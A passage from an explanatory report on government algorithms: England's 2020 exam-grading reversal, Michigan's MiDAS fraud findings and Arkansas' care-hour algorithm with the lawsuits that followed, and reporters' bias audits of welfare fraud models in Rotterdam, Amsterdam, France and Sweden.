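Ofqual concluded that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because people will not trust grades they had no chance to influence. It cited the withdrawal of similar models in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. This is good evidence against adjusting teachers' grades in that way, but weaker evidence that no version could have worked, because none of the four nations tried looser limits on the national total together with a full appeal for each pupil, which is close to what critics had asked for in July.

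Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) later found that appeals were essential to the design, because some pupils' grades from the formula might be unreliable and someone had to look at more evidence about those pupils after results day. The reversal came before that appeals process could be used.

### Who left, and the statistics regulator's review

Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, would leave because the prime minister wanted new leadership there. Williamson, who had cancelled the exams and ordered the adjustment, remained education secretary until September 2021.

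Ofqual apologised and accepted a share of the responsibility. It said that Williamson had decided to adjust teachers' grades, that carrying out the decision was "entirely down to Ofqual", and that it had kept his department fully informed about the risks. By that account, Williamson was at least as responsible as the officials who lost their jobs.

The Royal Statistical Society asked for a review on 14 August, the day after results. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) agreed four days later, after the formula had been dropped, Tes reported. According to *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020), the review would examine whether the models in all four nations were fit for purpose, and whether the regulators had developed and explained them in a way that supported public confidence. It did not cover individual results or government policy, and the lead regulator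 said it was not meant to apportion blame.

The watchdog published its report on 2 March 2021. It concluded that it would have been hard to win public confidence in any grades based on a model, and it urged public bodies to be open about such models and to involve the people affected from the start. Its advice could help with later models, but the report did not settle whether ministers should have ordered this one.

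### The cost of the reversal

Restoring teachers' grades repaired the harm to most pupils within days, but it brought back the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent. About 38% of A-level grades in England were now at A or A*, up from 25% the year before. Many more applicants now met their university offers, so the government lifted its limit on student numbers to let universities admit more of them. Some pupils had already accepted other places or found that their course was full. Ofqual warned that the reversal would also affect the next year's pupils, who would compete for the same opportunities.

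In 2021 the government cancelled exams again and let teachers decide the grades without a formula. The share of grades at A or A* rose to about 44%. Exams returned in 2022, and Ofqual lowered grades in two stages. By 2023 the share was close to its 2019 level, at about 27%.

Teachers' grades were fairer to the best pupil in the class of 20, because her result no longer depended on pupils who had left the school. They were less fair between schools, because nobody had corrected for some teachers grading more generously than others. Some subjects were also graded more generously than others, and Ofqual said in December 2020 that it would have to even out these differences in 2021.

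Ofqual found no sign that the formula widened the gap between richer and poorer pupils, but its *Annex Q* (2020) shows that the formula lowered better-off pupils' grades more than poorer pupils' at A and A*, and did the opposite at lower grades. Restoring teachers' grades therefore helped better-off pupils more at the top of the scale and poorer pupils more at the bottom. These comparisons cannot show which grades were correct, because nobody sat the exams.

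The reversal helped pupils least at schools that had proposed grades in line with their past results. Ofqual had told schools in May how many years of results its formula would use, partly so that they could propose realistic grades, and these schools had in effect applied the formula themselves. When Ofqual dropped the formula, their pupils kept the lower grades, while pupils at schools that had proposed more generous grades moved up.

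## Lawsuits against benefit systems in Michigan and Arkansas

The people whom Michigan's unemployment system accused of fraud found out one at a time, often after the state had taken their tax refunds. In Arkansas, disabled people learned that they would get fewer hours of care, but not how the state had calculated the number. In both states, lawyers for low-income people noticed the pattern and sued.

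### Why Michigan let software find fraud

Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the agency was short of money. The 2008 recession pushed unemployment in Michigan to 15.3%, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion. State auditors found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

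In 2011 Michigan's governor signed a law that shortened unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and paid for fraud-detection software, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The state's unemployment agency spent more than US$47 million on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, and laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

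CSG, a consulting firm, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to accuse people of fraud. It also suggested removing some of the innocent explanations that people could choose on the fraud questionnaire. But CSG wanted an examiner to review each decision the software recommended, and the form to tell people more clearly what the agency suspected. The agency rewrote the questionnaire so that software could process the answers, but it left out the clearer wording and let MiDAS make many of the decisions itself.

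### From a mismatch to a fraud bill

MiDAS went live in October 2013 and also searched old claims, some from as far back as 2007. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a suit for damages, sets out how it worked:

1. The software compared employers' records with what claimants had reported, and flagged differences.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and people who received paper had 14.
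3. If no answer came in time, the system found that the person had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also said that any mistake was unintentional.
4. It sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty, and gave the person 30 days to appeal.
5. If nobody appealed, it sent a bill with interest. It then had the state and federal tax authorities hand over the person's tax refunds, and if that was not enough, the agency took part of their wages.

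The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, and could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. A person who had received too much by mistake owed the overpayment, while a person who had committed fraud also owed a penalty of up to four times that amount, compared with 10% under Robodebt. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the damages suit, received a demand for US$7,095 in benefits and a penalty of US$28,380.

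Many people never saw the MiDAS questionnaire. It arrived in an online account that most claimants checked only while receiving benefits, but it covered benefits they had received months or years earlier. Unlike the old form, it did not warn people that failing to respond would count as fraud. Letters went to old addresses. According to a state audit cited by Undark, the agency received more than 260,000 calls during business hours in one month of 2014 and left about 90% unanswered.

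Claimants were sometimes partly at fault. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and had not read letters in her account. But the agency wrongly treated ignoring a letter as proof that a person had lied on a claim form two years earlier.

### Spread wages and trusted employers

One rule resembled income averaging in Robodebt. Employers reported wages quarterly, but people claimed benefits weekly. Kevin Grifka earned US$9,407.13 in 2015 before his employer laid him off in early February. The agency divided this by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned US$723.62 in each week, including the weeks when he was out of work. CSG had recommended spreading earnings this way when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

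MiDAS also accepted the employer's account when the worker's differed. Carmelita Colvin, who had worked for a cleaning company, received a demand for more than US$13,000 because her employer had reported that she quit. Colvin said that the company had suspended her and never called her back. Her employer testified in late 2019 that the report relied on second-hand accounts from two other workers. A judge dismissed the case in early 2020, nearly six years after the accusation. In the meantime, a county sheriff's office had refused Colvin a job because of the accusation.

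Faulty data may have caused further errors. Government Technology reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem converting records from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. It also reported that, according to agency records, officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before they stopped letting the system run without human review.

### What the 93% and 85% error rates measure

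The state published several error rates for MiDAS, and news reports often quote the highest without saying what it covers.

| Rate | Fraud findings counted | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 22,427 that the agency had reviewed by late 2016, made by software alone | The agency reversed 20,965 |
| 85% | 40,195 made by software alone, which nobody had appealed | The agency had reversed about 34,200 by August 2017 |
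| 44% | 22,589 that software started and an investigator then handled, which nobody had appealed | The agency had reversed about 9,900 by August 2017 |
| 92% | Those that claimants appealed to a judge | Judges reversed, dismissed, changed or returned them |

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports the 93%, which comes from the first review, carried out by the agency with the US Department of Labor. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the 85% and the 44%, from the finished review. The 85% is the better figure for software acting alone because it covers nearly twice as many cases. The 40,195 cases probably include the 22,427 reviewed first. If so, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the rest.

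Both figures measure how many fraud findings were wrong, but a person wrongly found to have committed fraud could still owe money. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone, so they still owed the overpayment but not the penalty. An earlier update from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reported that only 5% of the reversals involved no overpayment. These figures suggest that MiDAS, which the state had built to punish fraud, was much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud.

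Even when an investigator was involved, 44% of fraud findings were wrong, which weakens the argument that human involvement would have solved the problem. The error rate without an investigator was 85%, but investigators probably received different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much they helped. Agency staff could decide cases using the same logic trees as the software, and an official who must find fraud whenever a form goes unanswered will make the same mistake as the program.

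The 92% figure is the least reliable measure of the system as a whole, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and judges sometimes sent a case back without deciding who was right.

### Lawyers notice a surge in appeals

Steve Gray ran a clinic at the University of Michigan where law students helped unemployed people. He noticed a jump in fraud cases around the time MiDAS started and called it "robo-fraud", according to Michigan Public (2015). In 2014 the agency made more than 26,000 fraud findings, over five times its yearly average. The Sugar Law Center, a non-profit legal group in Detroit, helped hundreds of accused people. By comparing their cases, its lawyers worked out that the system was searching six years of claims. They also worked out the rules it was applying, which the agency had not published.

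In April 2015 the Sugar Law Center, the United Auto Workers union and several claimants filed a federal lawsuit against officials. That month the number of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In August the agency stopped using MiDAS alone to decide fraud cases.

Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency, said she gave that order because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. In its 2021 ruling in Cahoo's case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described earlier warnings from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". The judge could not tell whether he had advised Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both.

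The agency stopped the practice without accepting that it had been illegal. In September 2015, a US Department of Labor official told Moffett-Massey that an automated system could not decide that someone had committed fraud, and that people must have a chance to respond before that decision is made. She replied that staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. The Department of Labor formally found a violation in November.

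The lawsuit was filed four months before the shutdown, but the surge of appeals, hostile press coverage and staff complaints also preceded the shutdown, so it is uncertain how much the lawsuit contributed. The lawsuit did more to help people whom MiDAS had already accused.

### The state audit and the 2017 settlement

In February 2016, Michigan's Auditor General reported that judges had upheld the state's unemployment agency in 8% of fraud appeals, compared with 21% of other appeals. A second audit, in April, found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

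The audits supplied evidence but did not reopen anybody's case. The governor's office said that state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. According to Michigan Public (2016), Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, replied that the US Department of Labor had told him this was untrue of cases in which the state had broken federal rules. The agency then began the review that produced the 93% figure. On 5 January 2017 the state moved Moffett-Massey to other work, according to the Associated Press (2017).

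Four weeks later the two sides settled the federal lawsuit. The agency agreed to stop collecting money from people whom MiDAS had accused, review the remaining cases and report on its progress for two years. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) presents the deal as confirming reforms the agency had already made. That is largely true for new cases, but the deal made a large difference for old ones because a court could now enforce the review. The settlement included no damages because the plaintiffs had asked only for changes in practice, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (2017).

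By August the agency had reviewed 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people and reversed 43,928 of the findings, or nearly 70%, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The refunds came to US$20.8 million. That year legislators banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy found by a computer. They also reduced the fines, improved the notices and gave accused people a right to a free lawyer. In 2019 a new governor put Gray in charge of the agency he had fought. Gray resigned the following year.

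### Bauserman's eight-year case

Refunds returned the money the state had taken, but they did not compensate people for a bankruptcy or a lost home. People seeking that compensation had to bring other lawsuits, and the most successful was a class action in the state courts.

Grant Bauserman had worked for a manufacturer and received benefits in 2013 and 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and billed him US$19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while the dispute was still open. That September it accepted that he had been entitled to every payment, and later returned his money.

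Unlike Madeleine Masterton in Australia, Bauserman could continue after the agency dropped its claim, because he wanted damages for the way the state had treated him. The case reached the state's highest court twice:

- **2015:** Bauserman and two others sued the agency for taking people's property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard.
- **2017:** An appeal court threw the case out as too late.
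- **2019:** The Michigan Supreme Court revived it. The six months for filing ran from the day the state first took a person's money, not from the day it sent the notice.
- **2022:** The same court decided by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state when it violates their constitutional rights.
- **October 2022:** The state agreed to pay US$20 million.
- **January 2024:** A judge gave final approval.

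The Michigan Supreme Court's 2022 ruling in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* was the most important for people other than the plaintiffs. The state argued that unemployment law already let claimants appeal. The majority answered that the plaintiffs were challenging the use of MiDAS to take property unfairly, not a benefit decision, and that no other remedy covered that. It reasoned that a constitutional right without a remedy is not a right at all. Justice Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature can create a right to sue for money, and that the majority had left judges free to reject any remedy that differed from their own. That is a serious objection in a system that separates lawmaking from judging, but here the legislature had created no way for people to claim compensation for the harm, and the state was the defendant.

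### Who was left out

About 3,200 people shared the US$20 million, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). That is an average of US$6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said everyone would get more than they had lost, with extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event as a result.

The six-month deadline excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. By then, MiDAS had been accusing people for 17 months. Someone who lost a tax refund in spring 2014 would have had to act by that autumn, when lawyers were still trying to find out why so many clients had the same problem. Karl Williams, one of the three people who brought the case, missed the deadline. The earliest victims could get a refund through the agency's review, but no share of the compensation.

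Other people remained in debt. In March 2020 the new head of Gray's old clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing nearly 20,000 people whom MiDAS had accused. That is close to the 18,856 findings that the agency had reviewed and upheld, so the two sides may have been disagreeing about those cases.

Cahoo and four others instead sued officials and contractors in federal court. US officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless earlier cases had made clear that their conduct was illegal. In 2019 a federal appeals court let the case continue because the right to a hearing before the state takes someone's benefits was well established (Justia, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, 2019).

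Four years later the same court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, gave the two remaining officials immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* A judge had already refused to let the plaintiffs represent a larger group, and the court examined the cases of the four who remained. The state had accused them of fraud through MiDAS after their benefits ended, sent them notices allowing 30 days to appeal, and taken their money months or years later. The court held that no earlier case had clearly made the notices illegal, without deciding whether they were adequate. Claims against two contractors were still pending at the time.

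### How Arkansas allotted hours of care

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and frail people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, nurses visited people and used their own judgement to decide how many hours of care each person needed. People over 65 could get up to about 48 hours a week, and younger disabled people up to 56.

In January 2016 Arkansas merged its two programmes into one, ARChoices, and began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, to decide how many hours of care each person received. A nurse still asked the questions, but software used the answers and the person's medical diagnoses to place them in a group with a fixed number of hours. Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that most people could no longer get 40 hours a week. More hours were available to people who met special criteria, such as needing a machine to breathe.

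People lost care although their health had not improved. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, said most recipients went from about eight hours of care a day to about five. Seven of his clients, with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia, lost an average of 43% of their hours. They went without meals, risked falls and sat in their own waste, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2017). The litigation also uncovered coding errors. For example, the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, which mostly lowered the hours of the people affected.

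The Arkansas Department of Human Services defended the algorithm as an "objective tool". It said the federal government, which helps pay for the ARChoices programme, had approved it on the understanding that the state would use such a tool. The argument for objectivity has some merit, since two nurses can reach different answers about people with the same needs. But a consistent formula can still give everyone too little care, and the department had changed the amount of care as well as the method of deciding it.

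### Notice, contempt and a "manufactured emergency"

Legal Aid won its first case in 2016, when a federal court found that the department's letters had not properly notified people of the cuts. Better letters would let people contest their own hours but would leave the algorithm in place.

In January 2017 the seven clients therefore sued in state court over how the department had adopted the algorithm. Arkansas law requires an agency to announce a new rule at least 30 days ahead and take public comments. The department's notice about ARChoices did not mention the new way of allotting hours, and the department had told recipients they would continue to receive "the same services". In February Judge Wendell Griffen stopped the department from cutting the seven clients' hours. All other recipients remained subject to the algorithm for another 15 months.

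On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The department responded within days with an emergency rule, which state law allows without public notice when there is "imminent peril" or a federal requirement. A committee of legislators approved the emergency rule. The department argued that the ruling had caused the emergency by leaving no approved way to assess people.

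Griffen suspended the rule and on 23 May found the department in contempt of court. He called the emergency "manufactured" and noted that no officials had testified that they had asked the federal government whether it required this algorithm.

The department then followed the normal procedure and held five public hearings in July. Disabled people told legislators what the cuts had done to them, and the health committees of both chambers recommended rejecting the rule. In September another panel approved it anyway, although its chairman said this was "not the system we want", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

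The panel had a practical reason to approve it. The department had not assessed new applicants since the ruling, and by the end of August 1,869 people were waiting for their first hours of care. Luke Mattingly, who ran a local agency for older people, agreed that the cuts had been wrong, but said that for someone with no care, "30 hours still goes a long way". Legal Aid had asked Griffen to make the department go back to nurses' judgement, which would have ended the freeze without the algorithm. The department said federal officials would not allow a return to nurses' judgement.

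### The replacement and the second round of cuts

Arkansas replaced RUGs in 2019 with a simpler system that still used algorithms. The new system found about 30% of the people in the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyers. That would be about 2,600 people in a programme of 8,800, the size of ARChoices in 2018. Many lost their care immediately, before they could appeal. The lawyers say they warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

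The plaintiffs sued the responsible officials personally, because states are generally immune from such claims for money. The officials claimed qualified immunity, but the trial court and the appeals court both rejected the claim. The state settled for almost US$500,000 and promised to fix its appeals process and explain the reasons for benefit cuts. This account comes from the plaintiffs' side, but the size of the payment suggests that the state thought it might lose at trial.

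Michigan's supervisors had won on the same defence, most likely because the four people in that case had already stopped claiming benefits when MiDAS accused them. Arkansas, by contrast, stopped care that people were still receiving, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that a state must hold a hearing before it ends welfare payments.

### Fair procedure instead of accuracy

The judges in both states ruled on procedure, and none ruled that people have a right to an accurate algorithm. Michigan's judges asked whether the agency had told people what it accused them of and heard their answer before taking their money. In Arkansas, Griffen asked whether the department had announced its method before using it.

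Courts rejected broader arguments. In the first federal case in Michigan, according to the Metro Times, the judge dismissed the claim that the penalties were unconstitutionally high but let the due process claim continue. The federal appeals court rejected an argument in Cahoo's case that the system had denied people equal treatment. Accuracy matters indirectly, because American courts consider the risk of a mistaken decision, among other factors, when they decide how much procedure the state owes someone. A high error rate is therefore a reason to require a better hearing, but not in itself a reason to ban the software.

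Procedural claims are easier to prove than claims that a system makes errors, especially when an agency keeps its method secret. De Liban could show that the public notice never mentioned the algorithm by producing the notice, without showing that the software had miscalculated anyone's hours or that a nurse would have done better. A procedural ruling can also stop a system for everyone at once.

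But an agency can obey such a ruling and keep the same calculation, as Arkansas did when it lawfully readopted the algorithm four months after Griffen barred it. The hearings still helped recipients by giving them their first chance to tell legislators about the cuts, and the department dropped the algorithm within months. However, the rule-making law gave recipients no control over the replacement, which removed some of them from the programme altogether.

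Gilman, a law professor who has represented benefit claimants, argues that due process, privacy law and anti-discrimination law together do not adequately protect people from automated welfare systems. The Michigan figures support her on due process, because a right to a hearing helps only people who ask for one. Nobody had appealed the 62,784 findings that the agency reviewed, and most of them were wrong.

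## Journalists who tested welfare fraud models in Europe

European welfare agencies mostly used machine-learning models to choose whom to investigate, so a person could get a letter asking for bank statements without learning that a computer had picked them. In Michigan and Arkansas, by contrast, claimants knew that the state had taken their money or cut their care. Any bias in the European models became visible only when someone compared the scores of thousands of people, so reporters and campaigners asked agencies for the models, with very different results in Rotterdam, Amsterdam, France and Sweden.

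### How reporters obtained Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it gave each of them a risk score between 0 and 1, using a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. Each year it investigated the people with the highest scores, 1,000 of them on average. Some only had to send documents, while others were visited at home by investigators who reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Hundreds of people lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

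Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities it contacted for *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) that was willing to share its code. The city also gave the reporters its list of variables, its own performance tests and its handbook for data scientists. It released the trained model file after months of negotiation, when it faced possible court action. The reporters needed that file to calculate a person's score, because the code showed only how the city had built the model.

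The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts summarising each variable. The reporters inspected the web file containing the charts and found the individual records used to make them, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data. Lighthouse Reports kept it for the analysis, relying on exemptions for journalism in European data protection law.

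### Scoring the same person twice

The computer built the model's 500 decision trees one after another, each meant to correct the mistakes of those before it. This method is called boosting. Within a tree, each answer determines the next question.

A person's age might matter in one decision tree only if she has children, and in another only if she has recently moved. The model therefore has no single weight for age, and the reporters had to measure the effect of each trait by experiment.

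The reporters first compared real groups, for example by counting how many of the women and men in the training data had scores in the top 10%. But women and men also differ in other ways, such as age or language skills, so the reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and left everything else unchanged. Any difference between a person's two scores had to come from gender. They repeated these tests for all 315 variables.

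Comparing average scores in the real data could give quite different results from changing one trait at a time. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average in the real data, but the gap was almost 0.02 when only gender changed. Some other difference between the women and the men, perhaps the women's better Dutch, partly hid the penalty for being female. For parents, the real data showed the larger gap. They were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, but giving everyone one child raised the share of high scores by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap came from traits that often go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

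Changing several traits together had much larger effects:

| Comparison | How many times as likely to get a high-risk score |
|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 |
| Poor instead of strong Dutch | 2.2 |
| Mother with money problems instead of a man with the opposite traits | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man | More than 5 |

Age mattered more than any other variable. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, and younger people scored higher.

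Some of the altered records described unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child, but the reporters also ran the tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results. A more serious limitation was that the city withheld the results of past investigations, so nobody outside could tell whether young people or mothers broke the rules more often. If they did, their higher scores would be what the city had built the model to produce. The experiment was still strong evidence of unequal treatment. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people for checks by language to be indirect discrimination by origin, so a group's higher error rate would not settle whether the practice was lawful.

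### What the model had learned from

Like the Dutch childcare risk model, Rotterdam's model was trained on past checks. The city had chosen some people for those checks at random and others because of anonymous tips or themed investigations, such as one covering all the young men on welfare in a neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The "fraud" label also included honest mistakes.

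This way of selecting people could create false patterns. Suppose tips uncover more rule-breaking than themed investigations, and the city investigates women mostly after tips. The model would then associate being a woman with rule-breaking, even if women and men broke the rules equally often.

The training data represented young people especially poorly. Recipients under 27 made up about 7% of the welfare population, so a representative set would have had about 880 of them, but this one had 52. The model therefore had very few examples of the group it treated as most suspicious.

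The city's own tests found the model only 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a problem in 21 cases out of 100, checks on people selected by the model would find one in about 32, and two-thirds of those people would be false positives. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, looked at the accuracy curve and called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, because a 50% improvement would let the city find the same number of errors with a third fewer investigations. But the city would concentrate those investigations on young mothers and people with poor Dutch.

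### Rotterdam's reply

Rotterdam accepted the main findings. It said its own tests had also found bias, and it had changed the variables four times before withdrawing the model in 2021. The city's audit office had said that using fluency in Dutch as a variable could lead to discrimination, and the city came to agree that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The city doubted that any such model could be completely free of bias.

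The city's account leaves some doubt about how it checked the model. The code included a script to test whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. It said "similar" internal assessments had revealed the problem. Reporters published their full experiment in March 2023, nearly two years after the city had put the model on hold, so the experiment cannot have caused that decision. But it let outsiders see how the model had treated people.

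### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

In January 2023 the same newsroom asked Amsterdam for documents about a model it was still developing, and the city complied immediately. Amsterdam wanted to check fewer welfare applications and find problems in a larger share of them. It also wanted to avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. Its model used 15 variables, compared with Rotterdam's 315, and none of them was gender, nationality or ethnic background. The designers chose a type of model that shows how much each variable adds to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

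Before it could test for fairness, the city had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
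| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. This can happen because the groups differed in how often an application needed investigating. The figures imply rates of about 47% for the Dutch applications in this data and 60% for the non-Dutch ones. When these rates differ, a model that makes any false positives cannot score equally for both groups on all four measures.

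Amsterdam chose to equalise, across groups, the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations were a burden that each group should bear equally. An agency that cared most about efficiency would probably have equalised the share of flags that were wrong.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be false positives, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers were also biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men, but non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

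To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had needed investigating counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less if not. The city did the opposite for cases that had not needed investigating. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and suspicion. In a new test on the same applications, Western and non-Western people had almost the same share of false positives. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, and so had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

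### The pilot that reversed the bias

From June to August 2023 Amsterdam used the corrected model on all incoming applications, with real consequences. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city investigated more people, but was hardly more likely to find a problem than its caseworkers had been. In late November it announced that it would stop using the model.

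The model failed partly because more than half the cases in its training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers had normally flagged about 7% of recipients. The threshold of 0.56 was therefore probably too low for ordinary applications, and the city could have raised it. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The model had also replaced the caseworkers completely, so the city could not compare the two during the pilot.

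Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them the totals. The reporters had to trust those figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, this arrangement would allow outsiders to audit other models without seeing anyone's file.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that no statistical correction can remove bias from such models, because the data reflects unequal treatment in society. Amnesty wants governments to ban risk profiling in social security. Amsterdam's experience supports the first claim, because the city tried hard to remove bias from its model and ended up with a different bias. It is weaker support for a ban, because the caseworkers the model was meant to replace were also biased.

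### France publishes a new model while defending the old one

In France, campaigners did much of the technical work. Cnaf, the national family benefits fund, pays benefits to 13.8 million households and scores their risk of being overpaid. Around 2022 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net heard from claimants' groups that the same poor people kept facing checks. It asked Cnaf for the scoring system's source code, and Cnaf refused on the grounds that disclosure would help fraudsters.

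The group's lawyer, Bastien Le Querrec, describes what followed in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*. In December 2022 the commission that advises on access to public documents said Cnaf could keep the current version secret but had to release older ones. Cnaf handed over the 2011 and 2014 versions in 2023 but blacked out the criteria it still used. The group ran simulations and found that a household's score rose as it accumulated signs of hardship. The older code also targeted people on low incomes and recipients of a benefit for disabled adults. The group published the results in November 2023, and the newspaper Le Monde published its own investigation weeks later. Cnaf confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

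In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to make Cnaf abandon the model. Ten more joined in January 2026. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* reports that the Défenseur des droits, the official rights watchdog, told the court there seemed to be a presumption of indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says that a 2025 internal Cnaf study had also recognised discriminatory effects. The organisations want the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply across Europe.

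On 15 January 2026 Cnaf published the code of a new model, which had replaced the 2018 version that month. Five days later it still argued in court filings that the code of its current model should stay secret. The organisations then requested the 2018 code, the version in use when Cnaf made the decision they were challenging, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that it had received no answer. The written stage of the case was due to end in January, and the plaintiffs expected a hearing in the spring.

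According to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* (2026), the new model looks for overpayments likely to exceed €600 over six months, and an inspector decides whether to open a check. Cnaf says the model accounts for less than 1% of its checks, which could still be up to about 315,000 of the 31.5 million in 2024.

Cnaf says it left out nationality, sex and exact address. It also dropped the variables for disability benefits because they did not predict overpayments well enough. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that receiving the minimum income benefit or the top-up for low-paid workers still raises a household's score. Cnaf says mistakes are more common with these payments because they depend on income that people declare every three months. That explanation is reasonable, but it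 also means that any model trained to find the mistakes will concentrate on people with little money. Since March 2025 the state has filled in those declarations in advance, which should prevent some mistakes without scoring anybody. Cnaf has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check how strong the link between these payments and mistakes was.

A Cnaf working group on ethics discussed random checks as an alternative. According to the minutes, published by Cnaf (2025), a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid because models that target people carry a high risk of lawsuits in Europe. Random checks would spread the burden evenly, but if the model finds errors more often than random selection would, inspectors would have to check more honest people to recover the same money.

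### Sweden refuses, and a watchdog supplies the data

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, began using machine learning to select people for checks in 2013. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet investigated the model for a benefit that pays parents who stay home with a sick child. The agency rejected their first request for information in October 2021 and nearly all of the dozens they made over the next three years, and the reporters went to court twice. When they tested the agency by asking for figures it had already printed in its annual reports, it replied that the figures were confidential.

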